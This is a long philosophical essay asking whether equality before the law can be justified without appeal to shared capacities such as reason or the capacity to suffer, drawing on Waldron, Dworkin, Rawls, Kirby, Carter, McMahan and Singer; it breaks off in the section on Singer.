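# Equality Before the Law: Can It Be Justified Without Appeal to Shared Capacities?

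## What does it mean to say that people are equal before the law?

Equality before the law is the principle that the same laws bind and protect everyone, and that officials apply them without regard to rank or person. Most legal systems recognise it in some form, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies it. Suppose a woman designs bridges and follows parliamentary debates closely, while her brother left school early, struggles to understand contracts and decides how to vote from casual conversation. Each has one vote, and a stranger who punches either of them commits the same offence and answers to the same court. A justification of equality before the law has to explain why they should be treated the same even though they are plainly unequal in knowledge and judgement.

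Jeremy Waldron's *The Substance of Equality* (1991) describes a country that is about to give every adult the vote and considers counting college graduates' votes twice, on the grounds that graduates know more about the world and public affairs. John Stuart Mill made a similar proposal in the nineteenth century. Supporters of such a scheme can defend it as equal treatment, since everyone has a vote and faces the same test of how much it should count. The word "equal" therefore can't settle whether to adopt the scheme, and the argument has to be about the reasons for and against it.

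For most of recorded thought, equal status was the view that needed defending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the dominant doctrine from Plato and Aristotle onwards was that like cases deserve like treatment, which gave a slave or a non-citizen no claim to be treated as a free citizen's equal. In the eighteenth century Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that people mistook inequalities produced by their own institutions for natural ones, then cited nature to defend those institutions. He still thought the subordination of women reasonable, and Mary Wollstonecraft attacked him for it in 1792.

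### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that the engineer and her brother are equals may be about how officials apply the law, what the law contains, what moral standing the two people have, or how much each of them should have.

Equality before the law, in the sense defined above, depends mostly on whom the law covers and how officials apply it. In another of Waldron's examples, a constitution gives all citizens the right to assemble peacefully, but the police always break up black citizens' demonstrations, supposedly in the interests of public order, and leave white demonstrators alone. The officials are at fault for this failure of equality before the law, since nothing is wrong with the text of the constitution.

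A further demand is that the laws themselves protect people equally. In *The DeFunis Case* (1976), an essay for The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recalled that in the 1940s the University of Texas Law School refused a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved the school for whites. The admissions officer may have applied the rule accurately and without favour to every black applicant, but the rule itself was wrong, and the Supreme Court struck it down under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids any state to deny a person the equal protection of the laws. In international law, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989) reads Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as covering both the content of laws and their application, so a state that adopts a law must make sure that its content does not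 discriminate. The Committee did not take this to require identical treatment. The Covenant itself forbids death sentences for people under eighteen and the execution of pregnant women, and the Committee allowed other distinctions that rest on reasonable and objective criteria and serve a legitimate purpose. Courts have developed their own tests of when two people are alike enough to require the same treatment.

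Basic equality is a moral claim that could be true even in a country with no laws. In *The Problem of Basic Equality*, Kirby (2024) defined it as the claim that all, or nearly all, humans possess some basic moral property equally. He deliberately left the property unspecified because philosophers have variously spoken of equal worth, equal consideration, equal respect and equal standing. On his account, such a property is basic if people acquire it in the normal course of birth and growth, they cannot easily lose or transfer it, and other considerations rarely if ever override it. A claim to count for as much as anyone else might meet these conditions, but a claim to one's salary meets none of them.

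Equal distribution concerns people's shares of goods, which might be opportunities, resources or welfare. Schwarzschild, in *Constitutional Law and Equality*, listed all three among the things that people could have equally, alongside respect and legal rights. Equal distribution can conflict directly with equality before the law. Hayek (1960), in *The Constitution of Liberty*, argued that if a government treats very different people alike, they will end up in different positions, and that it could even out their positions only by treating them differently. The same contract law and the same labour market will probably leave the bridge engineer richer than her brother. Hayek accepted that result as a consequence of freedom, and even as part of the case for it. Egalitarians do not accept it, but they and their opponents mostly agree about basic equality and disagree about what follows from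 it. Some egalitarians care less about shares than about a society without relations of superior and inferior, an ideal known as relational equality. Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, argued that this ideal too needs basic equality as its foundation.

The siblings' votes and their protection from assault fall under equality before the law and equal protection. These legal forms of equality may depend on basic equality. But Kirby also mentions philosophers who concede that basic equality may be false and still hold that moral arguments can justify many of the rights usually called egalitarian. So we can't simply assume that equality before the law requires basic equality.

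### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

Dworkin's essay was mainly about a later applicant, DeFunis, whom the University of Washington Law School rejected in 1970. His grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of several minority groups, and he claimed that the school's admissions policy denied him equal protection. The Supreme Court never ruled on the merits, because the school had meanwhile admitted him and said that he could graduate whatever the outcome of the case.

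Dworkin distinguished two rights. A right to *equal treatment* is a right to an equal share of some opportunity, resource or burden, and his example is the vote. A right to *treatment as an equal* is a right to the same respect and concern as anyone else, whatever share that produces. Suppose a parent has two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of the medicine that treats it is left. Tossing a coin would give each child the same chance of getting the dose, but it would show that the parent did not care equally about them. Dworkin concluded that treatment as an equal is the fundamental right, and that equal treatment follows from it only in some circumstances.

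On this view, DeFunis had a right to have the school weigh his interests as fully and sympathetically as anyone else's when it chose its admissions standards, but he had no right to a place merely because other people got places. The school could give his interests that weight and still decide that the gain to the community outweighed his loss. However, a policy that promotes equality overall can violate an individual's right to equality. If a law school picked a few middle-class students by lot and charged them double fees to pay for scholarships, it would make society a little more equal but would still wrong those students, since it could have raised the same money by spreading the cost over everyone able to pay.

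Dworkin saw that the distinction leaves much unsettled. A Texas official in the 1940s might have argued, without personal prejudice, that the state's economy needed white lawyers and that the gain outweighed the loss to Sweatt. If equal concern means only that Sweatt's loss must be weighed against the gain, it protects him only weakly. Dworkin thought that Sweatt's case could be distinguished from DeFunis's, but only by analyzing more closely what it means for a policy to make a community better off.

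Giving the engineer and her brother one vote each is equal treatment. Protecting them from assault is only partly so. Assaulting either of them is the same offence, but if the brother is an easier target, equal concern may require the police to spend more hours on his street than on hers. Both cases rest on the claim that the state owes the two of them equal concern. The story of the two children does not establish that claim. It persuades because everyone already believes that parents owe their children equal concern, and the same belief about strangers under a common government still needs a justification.

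### Facts and principles

The traditional answer points to something that people share, such as the ability to reason. Kirby set out the form that any answer of this kind must take. For a being P, a moral property M and a factual property X:

P has M because (1) P has X, and (2) whatever has X has M.

If P is the brother, the argument is that he can reason, that whatever can reason has moral worth, and that he therefore has moral worth. It claims that he has this worth because he can reason. Philosophers call X a *ground* of M when X explains why M holds. Two properties can go together without one explaining the other. For example, every voter in a country might have both moral worth and a number on the electoral register, but nobody would think that the number was the source of the worth.

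The second line of the schema is a moral principle, and it cannot be derived from facts about the brother's mind alone. Even a philosopher who bases equality entirely on capacities needs a moral premise. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on one, but they disagree about whether the argument also needs a factual premise and what that premise would contribute.

An appeal to a shared capacity could fix the *scope* of equality, that is, the set of beings to whom the principle applies. It could also explain why the beings within that set are equals. Kirby's schema shows how different these two roles are. If all humans can reason, and whatever can reason has moral worth, then all humans have moral worth. It does not follow that they have it equally. The engineer reasons better than her brother, and abilities of this sort come in degrees. The best-known objection to basing equality on a capacity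 starts from this fact.

In a review of a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, Waldron followed Westen in making a related point about votes. A liberal might argue that people are equally rational, that votes should be weighted by rationality, and that votes should therefore weigh the same. The principle that votes should be weighted by rationality does not mention equality. It yields equal votes if people are equally rational, but otherwise it yields Mill's system or something like it. Hayek saw the same danger when he warned defenders of racial and national minorities against resting their case on the absence of differences. He thought that anyone who argues this way has conceded that a real difference would justify unequal treatment, and that some difference will soon be found.

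Waldron also supplied a reply for the liberal, which is that whether two things count as equal depends on how finely they are measured, and that depends on the purpose. A laboratory balance will distinguish an object of 15.71 ounces from one of 16.01, while on a grocer's scale both weigh a pound. Similarly, an intelligence test would separate the siblings, but a cruder measure might be right for deciding who may vote, and on a crude measure both of them can reason. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that test scores alone refute equality. But the claim that people are equally rational now depends on a prior judgement about which differences matter for voting, which is what the liberal and the supporter of double votes disagreed about. The factual premise therefore looks less like an independent support for equality than it did at first.

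A factual premise would also have to explain different things in the two halves of the opening example. Waldron distinguished standards that apply to each person separately from standards that compare people. Protection from assault is mostly of the first kind. The brother has a claim not to be struck because of something about him, and his sister has one because of something about her. Their claims match only as a by-product. Votes are comparative, since the value of his vote depends on how much hers weighs. A fact that gives each of them *a* claim might be enough to explain why nobody may hit either of them, but it would not yet explain why her vote should count no more than his. Nor would it explain why an attacker should face the same sentence for hitting either of them, so criminal law can also involve comparison.

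### Three ways of doing without shared capacities

On the most radical reading, justifying equality "without appeal to shared capacities" may mean justifying it without any factual ground. The political theorist Anne Phillips defends such a view, holding that basic equality is a political commitment, "something humans make happen by asserting it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the worry that such a commitment covers all humans and only humans, with no reason given for drawing the line there.

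A more moderate position accepts that equality needs a factual basis but denies that this basis is a capacity. It might instead be membership of the human species or a relation to God. Hayek's case for equal laws relied on the fact that no person or group can determine conclusively what other people are capable of. This limits anyone who would rank people, however unequal those people may be. Even so, Hayek wrote of what another "responsible" person's mind is capable of, which makes a capacity a condition for being included. Other grounds that are meant to avoid capacities often need checking for the same problem.

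The remaining possibility is that a shared capacity determines who falls within the scope of equality, while something else explains why everyone within that scope is an equal. Ian Carter's theory has this structure. He accepts agency, the ability to act on reasons of one's own, as the mark of those who are owed respect. But he bases their equality mainly on the respect itself, which forbids looking behind a person's agency to grade the abilities that make it up. The engineer and her brother are both agents, so on Carter's view the state should not inquire which of them is the better agent.

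Each of these positions needs its own answer, because an argument against one may not apply to the others. A proof that equality must have some factual basis would defeat the view that commitment is enough, but not the view that being human is a sufficient basis. Evidence that people differ widely in their ability to reason is a serious problem for a theory that derives equal votes from equal reasoning. It is much less of a problem for Carter, who uses reasoning only to determine who is owed respect.

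## Can a shared capacity make people equal?

Carter's theory gives shared capacities a fairly small role, since on his view agency determines only whom the state must respect. The more familiar view is that some capacity, usually reason, also explains why people are one another's equals. But the engineer reasons better than her brother, and philosophers have tried for at least half a century to explain why such differences should not matter.

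### The argument from variation

Kirby's reconstruction of the argument against basic equality comes down to four steps.

1. If someone has a basic moral property, such as moral worth, this is partly because of some factual property that he or she has.
2. The plausible factual properties are *scalar*, which means that they come in degrees. Examples are rationality, intelligence, empathy, agency and a sense of justice.
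3. Human beings have these properties in different degrees.
4. If having some of a scalar property gives a being some of a moral property, then, other things being equal, having more of the first gives it more of the second.

It follows, other things being equal, that people are unequal in every basic moral property. Replacing "equal worth" with "equal respect" or "equal standing" does not avoid this conclusion, because the same argument applies to any moral property.

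People who reject the first step usually rest equality on a commitment, or leave it without any ground at all. Anyone who wants to ground equality in a shared capacity has to resist one of the other steps, and most of the dispute is about the fourth. Richard Arneson called the thought behind it a "pressure of reason". Arneson (1999), in *What, if Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, had earlier illustrated the same worry with a theory on which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet has first-class status. The theory is coherent, but if height is what matters, it is hard to see why someone of six foot eight should not rank above someone who barely clears six feet.

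The fourth step is only a presumption, and it fails in many ordinary cases. A driver who passes the test without a mistake gets the same licence as one who barely passes, because the pass mark is meant only to keep dangerous drivers off the road. Someone who believes in basic equality needs a similar explanation of why moral status should stop rising once a person has enough of the relevant capacity.

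Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, described three claims that cannot all be true: people's status depends on how much they have of certain traits, they have those traits to relevantly different extents, and they have equal status. Even a small difference in traits would seem to give a small difference in status, so it is hard to deny the second claim just because the gap between Einstein and most other people looks small beside the gap between human beings and other animals. Christiano added that traditional thought ranked God and the angels above human beings because of their far greater rational powers. That idea makes sense whether or not such beings exist, so people do not believe that increases above the human level could never matter.

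The argument from variation is about basic status, which people are supposed to have before they have done anything, rather than merit. Someone who commits an assault may deserve a punishment that his victim does not, and both can still have the same basic status. Arneson called merit earned worth and basic status unearned worth.

### Two problems, and a question of odds

A capacity that explains human equality also has to explain why most people don't extend that equality to animals. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, treated these as separate problems. The *separation problem* is to find a morally significant difference between all human beings and all other animals. The *equality problem* is to show how every human being could be equally owed the higher form of consideration that separates humans from other animals.

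In response to the first problem, people usually mention self-consciousness, autonomy, language or the ability to act for reasons. But newborn infants don't have these capacities yet, people with severe dementia have lost them, and a few people with radical cognitive impairments from birth never had them and apparently never could. Arneson quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old baby. McMahan concluded that no psychological capacity can separate all human beings from all animals. Many philosophers reply that the nature of the species, or some other relation to it, is what counts, but that reply no longer rests on a capacity that each person has.

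If the required level of a capacity is low enough to include very young children, it will probably include chimpanzees too, while a level high enough to exclude all animals will also exclude young children and some adults. Even where the line is clear, the people above it still have the capacity to different degrees. The engineer and her brother are both well above any level a chimpanzee could reach, so only the equality problem remains for them.

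Some sceptics conclude that human equality is very improbable as well as unproven. People vary in many abilities that could bear on moral status, including reasoning, self-control, empathy and the depth of their inner lives. For everyone to be equal overall, each person's strengths would have to make up for their weaknesses exactly. In a world of eight billion people, that would take nearly eight billion coincidences, one for each person who had to match the first.

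The odds are this bad only if moral status varies with small differences in ability. Billions of adults are all equally over 18 without any coincidence, and if moral status depended on a similar threshold, everyone above it would be equal without coincidence too. The sceptic can reply that anyone inside one range will fall outside some narrower one, and that a defender of equality must explain why the narrower ranges do not count. The argument from probability therefore adds little to the argument from variation, since both depend on whether a threshold can be justified.

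### Rawls's threshold

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls held that justice is due equally to every *moral person*, meaning anyone capable of having a conception of the good and a sense of justice. A conception of the good is a view of what is worth pursuing in life and a rational plan for pursuing it. A sense of justice is an ability to understand principles of justice and a normally effective desire to act on them. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls required only that they reach a threshold. He thought the overwhelming majority of mankind would reach it, and he counted children as equals because they have the potential to do so.

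Reaching the minimum is what Rawls called a *range property*, the all-or-nothing property of falling within a given range on a scale. In Waldron's example, a town just inside the state line is as much in Ohio as a town in the middle of the state. Similarly, two people can equally be moral persons even if one has a far better developed sense of justice.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the threshold. Suppose that someone could score the siblings' reasoning, and that the brother gets 40 and the engineer 80. If status is proportional to the score, his status stands to hers as 1 to 2. If all that matters is reaching 30, both of them have reached it and the ratio is 1 to 1. If all that matters is reaching 50, she has status and he has none, so the ratio is 0 to 1. Nothing about the siblings has changed between the three cases. (Strict proportion isn't essential to the first. Any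 rule on which 80 earns more than 40 is enough to make them unequals.)

A defender of Rawls therefore needs a reason for putting the threshold at 30 instead of 50, and another for ignoring the 40 points between the siblings. Rawls offered little on either. Arneson noted that Rawls did not try to say where the threshold lies, and thought that finding one above which differences don't matter looked hopeless. Kirby argued more generally that, whatever range supposedly makes people equals, a defender must explain why it matters when a range starting one point higher or lower does not. But if status depends directly on being in the range, there is no further fact to explain this, and the choice looks arbitrary.

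Vagueness is a smaller worry. Arneson accepted that the line might be thick, with a grey area in which it is indeterminate whether a being is a person. But even a thick line has to be drawn somewhere, and its thickness does not explain why differences above it should not matter. Christiano holds that a genuine threshold has to show up in the capacities themselves. Beings at the threshold must be able to do far more than beings below it, and only negligibly less than beings well above it. Rawls did not show that this is true of the minimum for moral personality.

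Human development makes it doubtful that a threshold of capacity can make people equal. Each of us began life below the threshold, and because the relevant capacities grow gradually, McMahan found it implausible that a child suddenly became everyone else's moral equal. He had defended a threshold himself in earlier work on the ethics of killing. He held that the wrongness of killing someone below it depended on the victim's interests, while all wrongful killings of innocent people above it were equally wrong, whatever the victim's age, temperament or intelligence.

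McMahan later considered a version with two thresholds. Beings below the lower one are protected only by their interests, which may be traded off against those of others. Between the thresholds, protection against being sacrificed for others grows with psychological capacity. Everyone above the upper threshold has the strongest protection. A growing child therefore approaches equality gradually, with no sudden change to explain. But the equality of those above the upper threshold is as puzzling as before. Someone barely above it has the same protection as the most gifted person alive, but slightly more than someone barely below it, whose psychological capacity is much closer to theirs.

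He still did not embrace inequality. He found it profoundly counterintuitive that killing would be worse the cleverer the victim, and he thought that publicising such a view would be dangerous even if it were true. But he felt that egalitarian commitments have "distressingly insecure foundations".

### Can luck explain why differences above the line don't count?

One answer to the second half of the problem is that nobody deserves to be cleverer than anyone else. Rawls regarded a stronger sense of justice as another natural advantage, and Christiano leaned towards a similar view, that differences in rational capacity above a threshold are like differences in natural talent. The engineer's 80 is partly due to luck in her natural abilities. If such luck, like her sex or race, shouldn't give her a higher moral status, the gap between her and her brother is irrelevant.

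The weakness of this argument is that luck also decides who reaches the threshold. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, objected that if the siblings' scores are due to the natural lottery, so is the fact that they scored at least 30. If we should ignore what is due to luck, we should ignore both facts, which leaves no basis for giving either sibling any status.

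Floris considered that a defender might treat the two facts differently because being a moral person is less a matter of luck than having some exact score, since the brother would still have been a moral person if things had gone slightly differently. But that would at most justify giving the exact score less weight. It would also reintroduce variation among moral persons. Of two infants who both grow up to be moral persons, one may have had a severe cognitive disability and come much closer to not becoming one, so luck played a larger part in that infant's case.

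The other defence, which Floris took from Christiano, is that crossing the threshold changes what kind of being someone is, while differences above it do not. On this view, the engineer could have scored 60 and still been herself, but she would not have existed if she had never become a moral person. However, very large changes above the threshold may also affect her identity. If she could understand only a few principles of justice and choose only between a few simple options, it is far from clear that she would be the same person. The defence would then depend on a controversial theory of personal identity, which is a poor basis for a principle that people of very different philosophical views accept.

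### From range properties to bare properties

Even if no number on a scale can justify a threshold, a new ability that appears there might. A being might become steadily better at reasoning until it could do something that no lesser reasoner can do, much as water gets steadily hotter until it boils.

Christiano thought that reflection on norms was such an ability. Other higher mammals may reason to some extent, but only rational beings can ask whether the standards that govern their conduct and beliefs are good. This is a reason to put the threshold where that ability begins. He inferred that rational beings do not exist merely for each other's use, and that anyone who can reflect at all has a right not to be treated as if they did.

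Kirby's main contribution was to show that arguments of this sort no longer rely on a range property but on a *bare property*, his term for the property of having something to any degree at all. Being more than ten metres long is a range property because it requires a cut-off, while simply having a length is a bare property. For Christiano, being above a certain level of general reasoning is a range property that brings with it a bare property, some capacity to reflect on norms. This bare property is supposed to give people their status.

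The switch deals with the charge of arbitrariness, because something important now begins at the threshold, but it introduces a new scale. The capacity to reflect on norms also comes in degrees, and Kirby asked why a greater capacity to reflect should not bring a stronger right. Suppose reflection begins at a reasoning score of 30, and each further point of reasoning adds one point of reflective ability. The brother then has 10 points of reflective ability and his sister has 50. If status is proportional to reflective ability, the ratio between them is 1 to 5, which is further from equality than the 1 to 2 that the threshold was meant to remove.

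One could consistently reply that nobody may use either sibling as a mere tool. That gives both a right, but does not show that the rights are equally strong. Kirby observed that a hierarchy in which some people are more available for others' use than their superiors are is conceivable, and has arguably been the dominant political theory in history.

George Sher proposed a property that seems harder to rank people by. He argued that people are moral equals because each is a subject with his or her own consciousness. Subjects differ in what they believe and want and in how well they think, but for Sher these are differences in what a consciousness contains or what produced it, and they do not affect moral equality, which depends only on being a subject. He inferred that a person with a simple plan has no less interest in its success than a person with a sophisticated one.

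This is a plausible thought about the siblings. The brother's hopes for his life matter to him, and they would not matter more if they were more intricate. As Kirby pointed out, however, Sher asserted the equal weight of their interests without explaining it, and people can be more or less conscious of themselves and of the world. Christiano had a different doubt, which was whether having a point of view gives anyone else a reason to do anything. A racist's point of view includes his hatred, and that is no reason to help him act on it. A manipulator may see things through another person's eyes precisely in order to exploit him. Christiano concluded that we must already think that a being has worth before its point of view can make demands on us. (Sher's proposal is about being a subject, and appeals to the capacity to suffer raise further questions of their own.)

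Tom Parr and Adam Slavny singled out the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning the capacity to form, revise and pursue beliefs about the good through critical deliberation. They held that our interest is in exercising this capacity at all, rather than in exercising it well. A poor chess player is playing chess just as much as a grandmaster is. Likewise, someone who makes a muddled plan for his life is still its author, and Parr and Slavny held that everyone has a weighty interest in being the author of their own life.

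Kirby replied that Parr and Slavny rely on general theories of self-authorship to establish that this interest has equal weight for everyone, and that those theories mostly assume the intuition in dispute. Someone who doubts equality will ask why people with a more complete, consistent and reflective conception of the good don't have a greater interest in living by it. The reply is fair, but its force depends on who bears the burden of proof. Parr and Slavny have described an interest that *could* be the same for everyone who can deliberate at all. Kirby's objection doesn't show that this interest varies, though it does show that they have not yet given the doubter a reason to agree.

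A property that doesn't come in degrees would avoid these problems. Arneson examined one candidate from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons differ from other agents in having second-order volitions. These are desires about which of one's own desires should lead to action, as when a smoker wants his desire to quit to prevail. A being either has such volitions or lacks them. But Arneson imagined a kind of deer that, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and briefly wills that desire to cease, without any prior reflection or later effect. The deer has a second-order volition, but it is hard to believe that this makes it a person while its near relatives remain animals. Arneson also imagined intelligent beings whose desires agree so well with their judgement that they never form volitions about them. These beings would still seem to be full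 moral agents.

One example cannot show that every all-or-nothing property will fail, but it does suggest why a suitable property is hard to find. Frankfurt's idea is attractive because we associate second-order volitions with reflection and depth, which both come in degrees. Without reflection and depth, having second-order volitions is still all-or-nothing, but it no longer seems important enough to settle a being's moral status.

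### Respect that declines to measure

The proposals so far appeal to a fact meant to make differences in ability irrelevant. In 2011 Carter proposed instead that we have a duty not to assess those differences. He called this *opacity respect*, because it requires us to treat anyone above a minimum level of agency as opaque.

As Kirby read Carter's argument, only agents are liable to attitudes such as praise, blame and resentment. If we looked inside a person and broke each choice down into the workings of stronger and weaker mechanisms, we would explain the choice away, and no agent would be left to praise or blame. Opacity respect protects agency from being explained away like this. It also stops differences in people's abilities from affecting how far we hold them responsible, so we have reason to treat everyone above the minimum as fully liable to praise and blame. Carter derived equal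 entitlements from this. Unlike Christiano, Sher, and Parr and Slavny, he derived equality from two moral claims together, not from a bare property alone.

Christiano found the proposal suspicious. Officials must examine people's capacities to see whether they reach the minimum, but must then stop, which would hide any higher status that greater capacities might give someone. Besides, a duty not to compare the siblings' status would show at most that we must treat them *as if* they were equals.

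In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) restated the view in reply to several critics. He accepted that the underlying differences in ability are real, but argued that there can still be good reasons to attend only to the range property, as people do throughout social life. He also held that moral or political status is a social construction, and that societies ought to make it depend directly on being in the range. A driving licence is a status of this kind, and nobody thinks that licensed drivers also have some further, unrecorded rank.

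This may be all that equality before the law needs. Judges and police officers have to treat the engineer and her brother as equals, and they can do so without a theory of the siblings' relative worth. But societies have also constructed unequal statuses, such as grades of citizen, so a defender like Carter must explain why equal status is the right one to construct. His reason was the duty of respect, to which Kirby raised two objections.

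The first is that duties can differ in strength. One either treats a person as opaque or does not, but it could be more important to treat some people this way than others, particularly when doing so means giving up something else of value. If the point is to protect agency, dismantling the engineer's agency would seem a greater loss than dismantling her brother's. The duty towards her would then be stronger, and the argument from variation would apply to opacity respect itself.

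The second objection is that looking inside an agent need not stop us from treating them as one. Under the common-law defence of provocation, a killing that would otherwise be murder counts as manslaughter if the killer acted in a sudden and temporary loss of self-control. A court that accepts the defence has assessed how much control the defendant had, but it still convicts him of manslaughter and holds him responsible, though less so than if he had killed in cold blood. Kirby took this to show that we can assess degrees of agency, and blame people accordingly, while still treating them as agents.

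Christopher Bennett had already defended Carter on this point, arguing that excuses such as provocation determine what a person can be said to have done, and that holding people answerable only for what they did respects their agency. Kirby agreed that this respects their agency, but thought it does so *because* the court looks inside the person. If so, respecting people sometimes requires looking inside them, which is incompatible with opacity.

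In his restatement, Carter wanted to rule out acting on assessments of people's *basic* agential capacities. Provocation concerns one loss of control on one occasion, and a judge can find that it happened without ranking the defendant's general powers of agency against anyone else's. If the engineer and her brother each killed under the same provocation, each could raise the same defence. This distinction answers much of the objection from provocation. It works less well for sentencing and parole hearings, where courts may consider a person's lasting dispositions and limitations, and it does not answer the objection about strength.

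### What would a better attitude have to be like?

Floris thought that Carter had found the right kind of answer, even if opacity respect was the wrong attitude. Whatever property gives people moral status also makes a certain response to them appropriate, such as respect or care. If that response required us to ignore differences above the threshold, we would have a reason to ignore them that did not depend on luck.

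Such an attitude would have to meet three conditions. It must be *fitting*, an appropriate response to the property in question. Opacity respect may suit competent adults, but children have a right to nurture, protection and education, which nobody can provide without finding out what the child can do. The attitude must also be *basic* enough to outweigh competing duties. Helping people often requires attention to what they cannot do for themselves, and Gabriel Wollner objected that if opacity respect prevents us from helping, we should give up the opacity. Finally, the attitude must be *independent* of equality. If we say that respect cannot vary because varying it would fail to treat people as equals, we have assumed what we set out to prove.

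These conditions clarify what any successor to Carter's theory would have to show. Floris did not claim to have a complete theory that meets them, and Kirby's objection about strength, published a year later, applies to his article. If an attitude is fitting because of a property that comes in degrees, more of the property may call for more of the attitude, or for a stronger duty to adopt it. The third condition rules out simply stipulating that the duty is equally strong for everyone. A reply would have to identify an attitude whose demands have a natural reason not to grow with the property, and critics dispute most of the candidates proposed so far.

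### A narrower claim about cooperation

Perhaps Rawls's critics have asked too much of his threshold. Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, pointed out that Rawls's subject was distributive justice, understood as the fair terms of cooperation among people who take part in a common productive scheme under public rules. Rawls was not trying to explain equal moral status in general. In the setting of distributive justice, he had a reason for his threshold: "those who can give justice are owed justice".

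To take part in such a scheme, a person must be able to understand its rules and willing to follow them. Someone with no sense of justice cannot do this. On Andersson's reading, the minimum for moral personality is therefore the ability to join the practice in which the question of fair shares arises. This threshold is not arbitrary, because it is set by what the practice requires. If understanding and following the rules takes 30, the line belongs at 30 rather than 50.

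The reading also weakens the argument that more of a capacity should bring more status. That argument is strongest when the capacity matters because it is valuable, since more of it is then presumably more valuable. Andersson's explanation does not mention the value of a sense of justice. The capacity matters because it lets a person take part, much as a ticket lets someone into a theatre.

An obvious objection concerns people who cannot take part in cooperation. Many egalitarians would call it a clear injustice if someone born with a severe cognitive impairment were worse off than everyone else through no fault of her own. Andersson agreed that she may have claims of justice, for example to compensation or assistance, but held that these fall under different principles from those for dividing the product of cooperation. The political philosopher Christie Hartley has argued that people with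 severe mental disabilities do cooperate, for instance by contributing companionship to family life. Andersson replied that this is a different form of cooperation with different aims, which may call for its own principles.

A critic might call this cheating, because the answer comes from the way Rawls framed the question. Andersson accepted that the answer depends mostly on the framing, and saw nothing wrong with that if how to divide benefits and burdens among cooperators is a distinct question. It probably is a distinct question, but the ability to take part explains at most why both siblings are inside the scheme. It doesn't explain why two participants with unequal abilities should have equal standing within it. For that, Andersson appealed to the moral arbitrariness of the differences between them.

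Andersson is better placed than Rawls was to make that appeal. Floris had objected that luck decides both who reaches the threshold and how far above it they get. Andersson can reply that he never used luck to explain the threshold, and that whether someone can take part is relevant for separate reasons. He still needs to show that arbitrary differences among participants do not affect their standing, and a supporter of unequal status can deny this.

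Andersson also conceded that a similar rationale would look highly implausible for morality as a whole. That limits the rationale's use here, because equality before the law covers more than the division of a social product. The idea could extend to legal duties, since courts can reasonably hold people to rules only if they can understand and follow them. But the law also prohibits assaulting newborn babies, who cannot follow rules. Explaining equal legal protection only by the ability to cooperate would therefore leave out the people who most need protection.

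### Who is covered, and why equally

Floris pointed out that the question of where a threshold lies concerns only who counts as an equal, and that a satisfactory answer need not explain why differences above the threshold do not matter.

Capacities plausibly help explain who falls within the scope of equality. They explain why the engineer and her brother can make promises, break laws and answer for what they do, while a stone cannot. This explanation holds even if the boundary is vague, since there can be clear cases on both sides. But capacities do not settle the whole question, because infants and people with profound cognitive impairments fall below any threshold of reasoning or agency that excludes all animals. Rawls included children by counting potential as well, but McMahan doubted that every human being has even that.

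In each of the more promising proposals, a shared capacity justifies equality only in combination with something else. Carter adds a duty not to measure it, and Andersson adds the idea of fair cooperation and the claim that natural advantages are arbitrary. Kirby doubted that having some degree of a capacity could ever be enough, and suggested looking instead at what people can achieve relative to their own abilities. Sher, and Parr and Slavny, could still be right that some interest is equally weighty in everyone who has it, but a person who doubts equality has no reason yet to accept this. The brother's ability to reason may well explain why the law addresses him and may hold him responsible, but it is much less clear that it can explain why his vote should count for as much as his sister's.

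## Does equal consideration rest on an equal capacity to suffer?

A punch would probably hurt the brother about as much as it would hurt his sister, although she reasons much better than he does. Pain therefore looks like a more promising basis for equality than reason. Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. He wrote in 1789 that we should ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. But people also differ in how much they can suffer. If equality required an equal capacity to feel pain, the argument from variation would apply to pain as it does to reason.

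The philosopher Peter Singer, Bentham's best-known modern follower, does not make equality depend on any equal capacity. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*, he lists the capacity for pleasure and pain among the ways in which human beings are unequal, along with intelligence and benevolence. He concludes that if the demand for equality depended on people actually being equal, we would have to give it up.

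### A rule about interests

Singer argued instead that equality is "a moral idea, not an assertion of fact". It prescribes that we give people *equal consideration of interests*, which means counting like interests the same, whoever has them. Singer found this principle in Bentham's formula that each is to count for one and none for more than one. Like Hayek, he did not want the case for racial equality to depend on a factual claim that a scientific study might overturn.

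Singer's historical example was Thomas Jefferson, who wrote much of the American Declaration of Independence and owned slaves. In 1809 Jefferson thanked the French bishop Henri Grégoire for a book on the literary achievements of black people. In the letter, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, he said he would be glad to see his doubts about their intelligence completely refuted. He admitted that he had formed those doubts in his own state, where black people had little opportunity to develop their abilities. But he wrote that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons.

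That October, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, Jefferson was less gracious. He complained that Grégoire had credulously collected every story he could find, and he suspected that a white neighbour had helped the black almanac-maker Benjamin Banneker. The second letter does not weaken the argument in the first, which was meant to hold even if Jefferson's doubts were correct. But it does show that the argument may change little in practice, since Jefferson could deny that talent is a measure of rights and still remain prejudiced and keep slaves.

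The Newton example also proves less than Singer needs. It shows that superior intelligence gives nobody a right to own or rule other people, but someone could accept that and still think Newton's interests should count for slightly more than a farmhand's. Singer replied that there is no logically compelling reason to infer a difference in consideration from a difference in ability. This is true, but it only removes an argument for inequality. Equal consideration is still a moral premise, which Singer asks us to accept because the alternatives look arbitrary.

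### What the capacity to suffer does

In Singer's theory, the capacity to suffer still determines which beings the principle of equal consideration covers, though not how much each interest counts. As Arneson summarised the theory, only beings with conscious experiences can have interests, because nothing is good or bad for a stone or a plant. The capacity to suffer is enough to give a being interests.

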